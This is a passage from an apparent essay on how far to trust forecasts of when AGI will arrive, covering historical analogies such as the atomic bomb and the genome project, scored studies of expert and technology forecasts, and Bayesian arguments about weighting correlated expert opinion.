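Leading physicists still had doubts in 1939. Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, according to Szilard, explained that he meant about 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. Niels Bohr thought a bomb possible in principle but impractical, because separating enough of the rare form of uranium would require turning the whole country into a factory.

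The next year, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only about a pound of this uranium. The true amount was many times greater, but their mistake helped persuade the British government to take the idea seriously. The United States then did roughly what Bohr had described. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and tested a bomb in July 1945.

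By then the physicists had an excellent measure of progress in *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. A chain reaction keeps going when *k* is at least 1. As Fermi's team stacked graphite and uranium in Chicago in 1942, they measured the neutrons and worked out in advance which layer would bring *k* up to 1. IAEA's *When the Atomic Age Began* (1967) describes the first chain reaction as "predicted in theory, calculated in advance".

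The atomic bomb also fails as an example of a field that expected a great result from a little more work and got it, though for a different reason. Before 1939 almost nobody thought a bomb was close, and afterward the people who understood it best expected building one to take an enormous effort. The case does show that eminent experts can be wrong to dismiss a technology, which is a good answer to anyone who rejects AGI on authority alone.

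### The human genome

In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years to map and then read all of human DNA, a sequence of about three billion chemical letters. Some biologists thought this would waste money that smaller projects needed, but few doubted that it could be done. Work began in 1990 with a target of 2005, and the project announced in April 2003 that it had finished, for slightly less than planned.

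The sequence declared finished in 2003 covered about 92% of the human genome, and researchers did not fill in the rest until 2022. By a strict standard, the project was therefore 17 years late instead of two years early, although the missing parts were highly repetitive and made little difference to most uses.

The medical forecasts did much worse. When President Clinton announced a first draft of the human genome in June 2000, he said it would revolutionize the treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Ten years later Francis Collins, who had led the American side of the project, acknowledged that it had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Researchers had found that hundreds or thousands of genetic differences, each with a tiny effect, contribute to common illnesses such as diabetes. Genetic sequencing now guides the treatment of some cancers and helps diagnose rare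 diseases, but these uses took much longer to develop than the publicity had suggested.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Was the main obstacle known? | Was progress measurable? | Did the money come? | What did people forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | No | Partly | Yes | A benefit |
| Fusion | Partly | Yes | Not as planned | A machine and its benefit |
| Gene therapy | Yes, to the critics | Poorly | Yes | A benefit |
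| Nanotechnology | Disputed | No | Not for assemblers | A machine and its benefit |
| Fission bomb | Yes, from about 1940 | Yes | Yes | A device |
| Genome | Yes | Yes | Yes | A sequence, then benefits |

In the two projects that succeeded, researchers could list the obstacles. The genome project needed cheaper and faster sequencing, and the bomb needed enough fissile material, a way to make it explode and a large industrial effort. Farber could not have made such a list for cancer. Gene therapists could have made one by 1995, but many had started trials before working on the obstacles.

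Being able to measure progress helped, but it wasn't enough to make forecasts reliable. Like Fermi with his *k*, fusion physicists have a single figure to track, which combines the density and temperature of the hot gas with how long it holds its heat. According to the IAEA's history, this figure doubled every 1.8 years after the invention of the tokamak. Even at that rate, a measure that starts millions of times too low can still be far from its target after decades. Reaching the threshold for fusion also doesn't make a power station cheap or reliable.

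Both successes needed money, but cancer research and gene therapy were funded too. Money helps most when people already know what to spend it on. As the genome project shows, fields also did better at reaching clear technical goals than at producing the benefits people hoped would follow, because those benefits depend on many other things going right.

AGI doesn't match any one of these cases. AGI research has more money than any of the six had. It also has better measures than gene therapy did in 1995, since AI test scores have risen quickly and forecasters have recently predicted some of them well. But nobody has an equivalent of *k* for AGI, a number whose required value is known in advance. Researchers also disagree about the obstacles. The academics and company researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues disagreed about whether new ideas were needed.

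AGI is a technical goal, which should make it easier to forecast than a benefit, but it is unusually broad. "A cure for cancer" sounded like one result but covered some 200 diseases, and success with four of them was little evidence about the rest. AGI likewise covers nearly all intellectual work. Success in mathematics and programming would be much stronger evidence that AGI is near if the same method could do the remaining work too. There is more reason to think current AI provides such a method than there was for chemotherapy in 1969, because the same models already write, program and prove theorems. Much of the disagreement between people who expect AGI early and those who expect it late is about how far that generality extends.

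The people who planned the two successes also expected a large and expensive effort, so these cases offer little support for the most optimistic forecasts. None of the six is a clear example of a field that correctly said it needed only a little more progress.

### Why six cases can't give a success rate

Two successes in six cases don't establish a one in three chance of success, even setting aside doubts about whether the cases fit. If the six were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%. They are not a random sample, because they are on the list only because people remember them.

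Suppose 200 fields made claims like Farber's and only 20 came true. If writers remember half of the successes and one in nine of the failures, they will list 10 successes and 20 failures. Now suppose 120 came true, but successes are easy to forget because the result soon seems obvious. If writers remember one in 12 successes and a quarter of the failures, they will again list 10 successes and 20 failures, even though the true success rate is now 60% instead of 10%.

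Failed projects are often forgotten because they end quietly when their funding stops, and nobody writes their history. Successes that arrive on schedule may be forgotten too. Fusion is famous partly because people are still working on it without having succeeded, so each new generation can repeat the joke about it. People also choose cases that help them win arguments, so skeptics about AGI have no reason to mention the genome project, and enthusiasts have none to mention gene therapy.

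The choice of scoring date also affects the count of successes. Gene therapy was a failure in 2000 and a success by 2020. Of the six cases, one would have counted as a success in 1990, and five may count as successes in 2060.

### What a fair sample would need

A fair study would collect the claims before looking at the outcomes. A researcher could take every government research plan and major review article from, say, 1960, 1970 and 1980, and list each statement that a transformative result was close. People who didn't know the outcomes would judge whether each statement met the test. The study would then follow every claim for the same length of time, including those from fields that no longer exist. It would also need evidence of how many researchers agreed at the time, which is the hardest part because polls like the 1972 survey of computer scientists are rare. Conditional forecasts such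 as the 1976 fusion plan would need a separate category.

Nobody appears to have done this for technologies in general. AI Impacts' *Possible Empirical Investigations*, a list of projects the group hoped to take on, includes finding past technological projects with clear long-term goals and estimating how long each took. Such a study would be close to what is needed.

*Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study of 101 articles published in six leading science journals between 1979 and 1983. Each article clearly promised a major use in treating or preventing disease. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in randomized trials, and 19 had at least one positive result. Only five were in licensed use, and only one of those was in wide use. Because the articles were chosen for what they promised, forgotten failures were as likely to be included as famous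 successes.

A larger review, *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, found a similar rate. Of 281 therapies tested in animals, 5% had won approval at least ten years after the first animal experiment, and half had reached some kind of human study. None of the 16 therapies for mental health disorders won approval, compared with 1% of the 166 for circulatory diseases and 20% of the 15 for cancer, although 15 or 16 therapies are too few to give a reliable rate.

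These studies give reason to be cautious about promises in published research, but 5% is not the chance that a whole field reaches its goal. A field can find a drug that works for a disease even if most candidates fail. A better comparison would count gene therapy as one case rather than counting each of its hundred trials.

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, made the most developed attempt to use such comparisons for AGI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he asked what someone should expect if they knew only how long people had tried and failed to build AGI. As a guide, he used other ambitious goals in serious scientific fields. The 11 achievements he listed, such as the development of antibiotics and the path from the first powered flight to the moon landing, took a median of 75 years.

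Davidson acknowledged in a supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, that he had picked his examples because they turned out well, and that he would ideally have gathered data on how often such fields succeed. He also used AI Impacts' data on famous mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians had solved about one in 170 per year. That sample was better, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

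His method begins with a guess at the chance of success in the first year of trying, 1/*N*, and lowers it after each year of failure. In the simplest version, if *f* years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next *m* years is

$$\frac{m}{N - 1 + f + m}$$

By 2026, AI researchers had been trying to build AGI for 70 years, counting from 1956. Davidson took the 11 successes to suggest an *N* between 50 and 100. With *N* = 100, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/179, or about 6%. To allow for the missing failures, he then cut the first-year chance by a factor of three. That makes *N* = 300 and the ten-year chance 10/379, or about 3%.

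Davidson deliberately left everything known about current AI out of these figures. His fuller model gives higher estimates because it also counts the growth in researchers and computing power. But the factor of three was a guess, and without a fair sample of past claims, nobody can say whether it should have been one or ten. With a factor of ten, the same calculation gives about 1%.

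## Studies of how accurate expert and technology forecasts are

Researchers have scored thousands of individual forecasts against what happened, but nobody has collected a fair sample of claims that a whole field was close to a breakthrough. Most of the scored forecasts were about politics, weapons, population or the price of energy. They still help in judging predicted dates for AGI, because the forecasters relied on expertise, intuition and trends, as AI forecasters do.

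### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades on the best-known study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to forecast events, and collected about 82,000 probability estimates. A typical question was whether a country's governing party would lose its majority, keep it or strengthen it. The answers to each question covered every possible outcome, so Tetlock could compare the experts with random guessing and with simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change.

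The experts were overconfident. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and roughly a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. They struggled to beat experts from other fields, or base rates for events such as changes of leader. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject the common reading that the study showed experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. They say reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did.

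Tetlock found that experts' thinking style predicted their accuracy better than their credentials did. He borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between foxes, who know many things, and hedgehogs, who know one big thing. Foxes combined several explanations and changed their minds more readily, and they were better calibrated than hedgehogs, who fitted events into one favored theory and gave more extreme probabilities. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own specialties, where they knew enough to explain away contrary evidence. A researcher reasons like a hedgehog if they base an AGI forecast entirely on the idea that scale is enough, or entirely on the idea that language models cannot reason.

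Accuracy also fell for more distant events, and Tetlock later wrote that it declined toward chance five years out. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked up the scores and found a smaller drop than he had expected from that description. The 2005 book included only a few forecasts for ten years ahead, so it can't show how accurate experts are over the periods that matter for AGI.

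### What made forecasters better

From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament run by a research agency for US intelligence. They recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different ways of working. About an hour of training in probability, including how to start from a base rate, improved accuracy by roughly 10%. Working in teams improved it by a similar amount.

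The project then put the most accurate 2%, the superforecasters, into their own teams. About 70% of them were still in the top 2% a year later, so luck explains only part of their success.

Pooling forecasts helped too. The Long Now Foundation, reporting on a talk by Tetlock, describes two refinements: giving more weight to the best forecasters, and "extremizing", which means moving the average further from 50%. Suppose several people give an event a 66% chance, or odds of about 2 to 1. If each has different evidence, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them has. One way to extremize is to square the odds, which raises the forecast to about 79%.

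That adjustment would be a mistake if everyone had the same evidence. AI researchers mostly read the same papers and see the same test results, so if many of them gave AGI by some date a 66% chance, their agreement would be little reason to raise the forecast to 79%. Staff at the leading companies are a partial exception because they see unreleased models.

Most of the tournament's questions closed within six months. Muehlhauser reports project data showing that ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance a year out, and about as well as they did four months before closing. This suggests their accuracy may decline slowly, but a year is short compared with most AGI forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were less accurate than experts about AI, so their skill varies by subject.

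### When to trust an expert's intuition

Many AGI dates are intuitions rather than calculations. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when such intuitions deserve trust in their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman was known for documenting errors in judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree, but largely agreed on two conditions:

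- The environment must be regular enough that signs a person can notice reliably come before particular outcomes.
- The person must have had long practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn what those signs are.

Experienced nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. They can sometimes recognize a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, because infected babies have similar symptoms and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not meet the conditions. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

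Forecasts of when AGI will arrive fail both tests. AGI has never arrived, so nobody knows which signs come shortly before it. The founders of AI thought success at chess would be one, and they were wrong. Feedback is also slow, since a researcher who predicts 2045 may have to wait two decades to learn whether the date was right.

But researchers who train models do get feedback on narrower questions. They run many small experiments, often see results within days, and can learn which changes are likely to work in a larger model, so their intuitions about the next model may be very good. Kahneman and Klein noted that a professional can be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others, often without noticing where the skill ends. An engineer who is usually right about the next training run could feel equally sure about AGI without any comparable experience.

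This test applies only to intuition. Someone who calculates a date from data on computing power and test scores doesn't need years of feedback, just as an astronomer can predict an eclipse without having seen one. The forecast's accuracy then depends on how good the data and assumptions are.

### Scored technology forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight technical experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to a bizarre mistake. About 45% were accurate, meaning that their average rating was in the top two grades. The best forecasts included satellite broadcasts to homes and the use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation.

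About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright suggested that computing was easier to predict because people in 1967 could already see its performance rising and its cost falling steadily.

Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, thinks this probably means they expected at least 90 of the 100 to come true. If they had given each one a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been about 0.45 (0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81), much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. But they said the book was not an attempt to predict the future, which makes their confidence harder to judge.

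Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied about 300 forecasts from many sources. They counted a forecast as correct if the predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead were correct, but only 14% of longer ones were, even though the rule allowed longer forecasts a bigger error.

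Fye and colleagues examined nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical trends were the most accurate about timing, while expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger follow-up with 1,055 scored forecasts, in which numerical trends again did better than opinion, and short-term forecasts better than long-term ones.

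*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same 30% rule to 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects ranging from population to energy. About 35% were correct. Trend analysis was the most accurate method, at 48%, and expert opinion was correct 16% of the time. But nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so the 16% may reflect that report more than experts in general.

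Kott and Perconti (2018), of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favorable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts of ground warfare in 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world. A technology counted if it had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use, and a partly correct forecast could earn partial credit. The average score was 0.76, with 0.87 for forecasts about sensing, communication and computing and 0.65 for those about weapons, armor and vehicles.

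### Why the hit rates differ so much

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Judges agreed on average that it had happened | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, for various dates | Happened near the predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, for ten or more years ahead | Happened near the predicted year | 35% |
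| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | A working system existed somewhere | 0.76, with partial credit |

This table could support a claim that long-range forecasts are right three times in four or one time in seven, and much of the difference comes from the scoring rules. For example, a forecast made in 1995 might have said that armies would have robot scouts by 2020. If the first one passed its tests in 2008, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct, but under the 30% rule it would be wrong because the robot came more than seven and a half years early. If the robot arrived in 2025 instead, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as wrong, but under the 30% rule it would be correct.

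Hit rates also depend on the choice of forecasts. For forecasts 11 to 20 years ahead, Fye and colleagues found a hit rate of 14% and Mullins found 33%, although they used the same rule. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to judge. They also removed caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became a plain prediction. None of these hit rates accounts for important technologies that the forecasters failed to mention.

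The hit rates also lack a good benchmark. Fye et al. and Mullins compared their results with random guesses, but Muehlhauser doesn't find their versions of a random guess convincing. He commissioned Mullins's study and advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about computing or information technology were more accurate than forecasts about most other technologies. Forecasts about computers are therefore a fairer comparison for AI software than forecasts about hibernation or laser weapons. But if the definition of AGI includes physical work, as HLMI does, forecasts about some of the harder technologies are relevant too.

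### Experts against trend models

Energy researchers have compared experts with trends more directly, because they have good records of what solar panels, wind turbines and batteries cost. A common trend model is Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. It says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-b}$$

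Here *C₀* is the cost when total production is *x₀*, *C* is the cost when it reaches *x*, and *b* determines how quickly cost falls. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, a tenfold increase (about 3.3 doublings) cuts it by just over half.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies. They fitted each law using only the data available up to some past year, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law produced the most accurate forecasts.

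In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked experts' and trend models' forecasts of 2019 energy technology costs against the actual costs. The models' median forecasts were closer than the experts', and the models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often. The experts were more confident, generally giving narrower ranges than the models did.

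Both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. The study covers one period and a group of related technologies, a limitation that co-author Laura Diaz Anadon acknowledges in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. One unexpected change could have caused many of the errors, so we can't conclude from them that forecasters always underestimate technological progress.

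Experts may also make cautious forecasts for social reasons. The researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that much in a decade. The doctoral student who told Field and colleagues that academics fear looking like crackpots described similar pressure in AI. In 2025, *Clean technology cost projections* still described many published cost projections as too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

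Forecasts from trend models also depend on judgment. *The structure of technological learning* finds that two reasonable models of the cost of equipment that makes hydrogen from water can give very different forecasts, even when they assume the same rate of learning. The forecast depends, for example, on whether a manufacturer in one region learns from production in another. AI forecasters similarly have to decide whether progress depends on computing power, the number of researchers or simply time.

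A promising approach is to ask experts about something they know better than dates or prices. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much it needed adapting for each customer. They then projected costs by matching the answers to the cost trends of similar technologies. In tests on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs.

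An equivalent survey on AGI would ask researchers which abilities AI still lacks and how difficult each one looks, instead of asking for a year. But turning their answers into dates would require records of how long similar gaps took to close, and the survey milestones since 2016 are only a start.

### Forecasts for ten years or more

Muehlhauser wanted to know how far a grant-making organization could rely on long-range forecasts, but he learned very little from past ones. Many were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a program that did well only on IQ tests would count. Other forecasts were precise, but the data needed to check them didn't exist.

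Most of the forecasters gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether those who were right half the time had been 50% sure or, overconfidently, 90% sure. Hardly anyone had recorded what a simple rule would have predicted. Few had planned to check the results, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful. Because the studies did not assign methods at random, a method could look good just because people used it on easier questions.

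Recent AGI surveys avoid some of these problems. ESPAI respondents give probabilities under a fixed definition, and LEAP's panel will vote to settle its AGI question. Muehlhauser describes using human judges in a similar way to score vague forecasts.

The best direct evidence on long-range forecasts comes from a small part of Tetlock's original project. In 1988 and 1997, he asked 47 people in total how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

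| | Specialists' Brier score | Other forecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons were clearly better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would get them. They also beat a rule that used the true base rate for each period, which nobody could have known in advance. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of getting nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for other forecasters, so their advantage didn't come just from predicting more often that countries would get them. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage. Accuracy in both subjects fell with time, but more than twice as fast for borders.

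Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several limits in this evidence. Only 15 of the participants were nuclear specialists, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of the answers were zero. Tetlock had also chosen things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. So the study shows that skillful forecasts 25 years ahead are possible, but not that they are common.

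The study also tested whether people adjust enough for longer periods. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening in each period, its chance of happening within *T* periods is

$$1 - (1-f)^T$$

A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance of happening within five years should give it a 19% chance within ten years and a 41% chance within 25, unless they expect the risk to change. Most forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their figures for longer periods by less than a constant risk would imply.

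The 2023 ESPAI answers don't show the same problem. The median chances of HLMI were 10% within ten years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. If each decade carried the same 10% chance of HLMI arriving, given that it hadn't already, the figures would be 10%, 19% and 34%. Researchers seem to expect that chance to be higher in later decades than in the first.

### Applying this research to AGI dates

The technology studies give a rough idea of how uncertain a single AGI date should be. Under the 30% rule, a 2026 prediction that AGI will arrive in 2036 counts as correct if AGI arrives between 2033 and 2039. If AGI predictions were as accurate as the long-range forecasts Mullins scored, this one would have about a one in three chance of being correct. Anyone who is 80% sure of that window needs evidence that ordinary forecasters lacked.

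It is much less clear whether to move AGI dates earlier or later. Forecasters in the studies by Fye and colleagues and by Mullins were as likely to expect events too early as too late. Energy experts expected too little progress, as AI researchers often have since 2016, but the founders of AI expected far too much. If most forecasters share an error, pooling their forecasts can't correct it.

The success of trend models applies to the measured parts of AI progress, such as computing power, costs and test scores. Test scores alone don't show how close AGI is, so even a forecaster who trusts trends more than experts will find expert judgment hard to avoid.

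It also matters whether forecasting AGI is more like forecasting nuclear weapons or border changes. It is like forecasting nuclear weapons in one way, because only a few organizations can afford to try and outsiders can see much of what they spend. But nuclear specialists in 1988 could study how several countries had built a bomb, including how long it took and which steps were hardest, while AI researchers have no finished AGI project to study.

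## Arguments for and against giving expert belief weight

Experts' opinions about AGI can be informative even if experts are bad at predicting when it will arrive. Their belief that AGI is near is evidence only if they would be more likely to hold it when AGI really is near. Similarly, a smoke alarm that often goes off by mistake is still useful if it goes off more often when there is a fire.

### Belief as evidence

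Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in light of new evidence, makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{near} \mid B)}{P(\text{not near} \mid B)} = \frac{P(\text{near})}{P(\text{not near})} \times \frac{P(B \mid \text{near})}{P(B \mid \text{not near})}$$

Here "near" means AGI arrives within ten years, and *B* is the level of belief a survey finds. The first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing the survey. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that level of belief is if AGI is near than if it isn't.

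Suppose someone initially gives a 10% chance that AGI is near, or odds of 1 to 9. They then learn that about a quarter of published researchers expect it within ten years, and judge this twice as likely if AGI is near as if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%. With a ratio of 5, the probability would be 36%. If the belief would be just as common either way, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%, however many researchers hold it.

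In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi asks why anyone should assume that an expert's judgment is evidence. In Bayesian terms, nobody should, because whether it is evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the expert is to make that judgment if it is true with how likely if it is false. That ratio has to be estimated for each subject.

The same survey result can lower the probability that AGI is near. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that most researchers would already expect AGI if it were near, and a 20% chance if it weren't. Learning that most do not expect it then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.8, or one half, which lowers a prior probability of 10% to about 5%. A quarter is a large share compared with the 1972 poll, in which hardly anyone seems to have expected human-level AI within ten years, though it is small for a technology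 that is supposed to be almost finished. But doubt among experts isn't strong evidence either, since leading physicists doubted in 1939 that an atomic bomb was practical, six years before the first test.

The 1972 poll is also some evidence against the claim that AI researchers always think AGI is near. If they did, the likelihood ratio would be 1. The belief has instead become more common as AI has improved. But fluent chatbots would probably have impressed many researchers even if AGI were fifty years away, so the ratio may not be far above 1.

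Giving weight to expert belief can mean counting the same evidence twice. A person who has already raised their estimate because of AI's test scores should not raise it again because researchers saw those scores and drew the same conclusion. The researchers' belief adds evidence only if it reflects something else they know or understand. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, accounts for this by starting from a probability that reflects the information everyone shares.

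### Why a thousand experts can count as five

Averaging many forecasts removes errors that differ from person to person, because some people guess too early and others too late. It doesn't remove an error that everyone makes. If each of *n* experts has an error with variance σ², and any two experts' errors have correlation *r*, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}$$

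With independent experts, it would be σ² divided by their number. So the *n* correlated experts are as good as this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this effective number to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. That number cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many experts there are.

| Experts | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
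|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

When experts' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the first ten experts provide most of the information, and the next 990 together add the equivalent of less than one and a half independent opinions. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, call such limits "remarkably low". *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the shared error as staying constant as the group grows.

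Kahn shows that the effective number of experts also applies to probabilities. Suppose learning that one well-calibrated expert believes a claim typically has a likelihood ratio of 1.15. If a thousand independent experts agreed, they would multiply the odds by 1.15¹⁰⁰⁰, a 61-digit number, making the claim nearly certain. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand experts count as five, so they multiply the odds by 1.15⁵, or about 2, which raises a probability of 10% to 18%, as above.

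Even with just two experts, the correlation between their errors greatly affects how much their combined forecasts should count. Suppose we would give an event a 50% chance before hearing from two well-calibrated experts, who give it 70% and 80%. Under Kahn's formula, the combined forecast is about 90% if their errors are independent, but only about 76% if the correlation is 0.95, which is barely above the 75% average.

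Nobody has measured the correlation between researchers' errors (*r*) for AGI dates, and it can't be inferred from the spread of their answers. Researchers could give dates a century apart and still share a mistake that makes every date twenty years too late. Their forecasts about mathematics suggest that large shared errors happen. To estimate *r*, someone would have to compare the same people's forecasts with known results on many questions.

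The philosopher Alvin Goldman reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once someone has heard the guru, the followers add nothing, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is. Goldman's proof splits the likelihood ratio for two experts, X and Y, who both believe a hypothesis *H*:

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

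The first fraction is the evidence from X alone. The second equals 1, meaning Y's agreement adds no evidence, if Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right. This can be true even if Y doesn't always follow X. For example, Y might adopt X's opinion 40% of the time, whether or not it is true.

A second expert's agreement adds support for a view if that expert might have caught the first expert's mistake. The second expert could have reached the view from separate evidence, or heard the first expert's reasons and looked hard for flaws. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people could assume experts are independent unless they have reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often learn from the same few colleagues.

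Most ESPAI respondents had not thought about AGI dates in depth, so some were probably repeating a view they had picked up from others. People who do think hard about the question may not form their views independently either. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) summarizes a survey that asked 91 users of two online forums whose judgment they relied on most. The most common answer was their own, but it is hard to know where one's own view came from. A commenter on *Broad timelines* usually gives probabilities close to a personal view to avoid "deference cascades", in which people copy one another, but finds that view hard to separate from other people's because it came from talking to many of them.

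A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. In the table above, ten experts with a correlation of 0.05 carry more weight than a thousand with a correlation of 0.2. Goldman's example is that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

### Reasons to give the belief weight

Researchers at AI companies see results, such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, before anyone else. This makes their belief stronger evidence, because it reflects information the public does not have yet. But much of that information becomes public within months, when the companies release models or publish results, so it should improve a forecast for next year much more than one for 2036.

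Researchers also know the obstacles to AGI better than outsiders do. Someone who trains models has seen many apparent limits disappear and others persist, and can tell a serious problem from one that only looks serious from outside. The best reply is that researchers know only the obstacles they have already met. Gene therapists in 1990 and cancer researchers in 1969 were also experts, but they were delayed by obstacles they had underestimated or not yet found.

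Another reason to give expert belief weight is that since 2016 researchers have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it, which makes a near-term date from them more credible. This argument is weaker than it looks because those errors were mostly about narrow tasks, and because researchers may have corrected or overcorrected for them when they shortened their timelines in 2023.

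Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI surveys, makes a more practical argument. In the survey's FAQ for AI Impacts, she writes that there is no alternative to guessing, because every policy already depends on guesses about the future. A government that decides to speed up or regulate a technology is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. She would prefer to use trustworthy models, but where none exist, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

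She calls the forecasts rough estimates and does not claim they are reliable. She thinks they are often a better reason to study a question urgently than to act on the exact numbers. Even an unreliable estimate can correct a false impression. For example, the surveys showed that some people who work in AI worry about human extinction, when people used to say that none did.

### Objections about skill and motive

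Experience building a technology does not make people good at predicting when it will be finished, and AGI forecasts meet neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition. The counterargument is that subject knowledge sometimes helps anyway, as it did for the nuclear specialists in Tetlock's long-range study and for AI experts in the 2022 tournament. The objection to trusting experts' dates applies equally to researchers who expect AGI in 2080, since they have no more practice at predicting its arrival than those who expect it in 2030.

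Financial interest is a more one-sided source of bias. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have chosen to fund studies of drugs that already looked good. But an outsider should still give less weight to a favorable report if its funder nearly always gets one.

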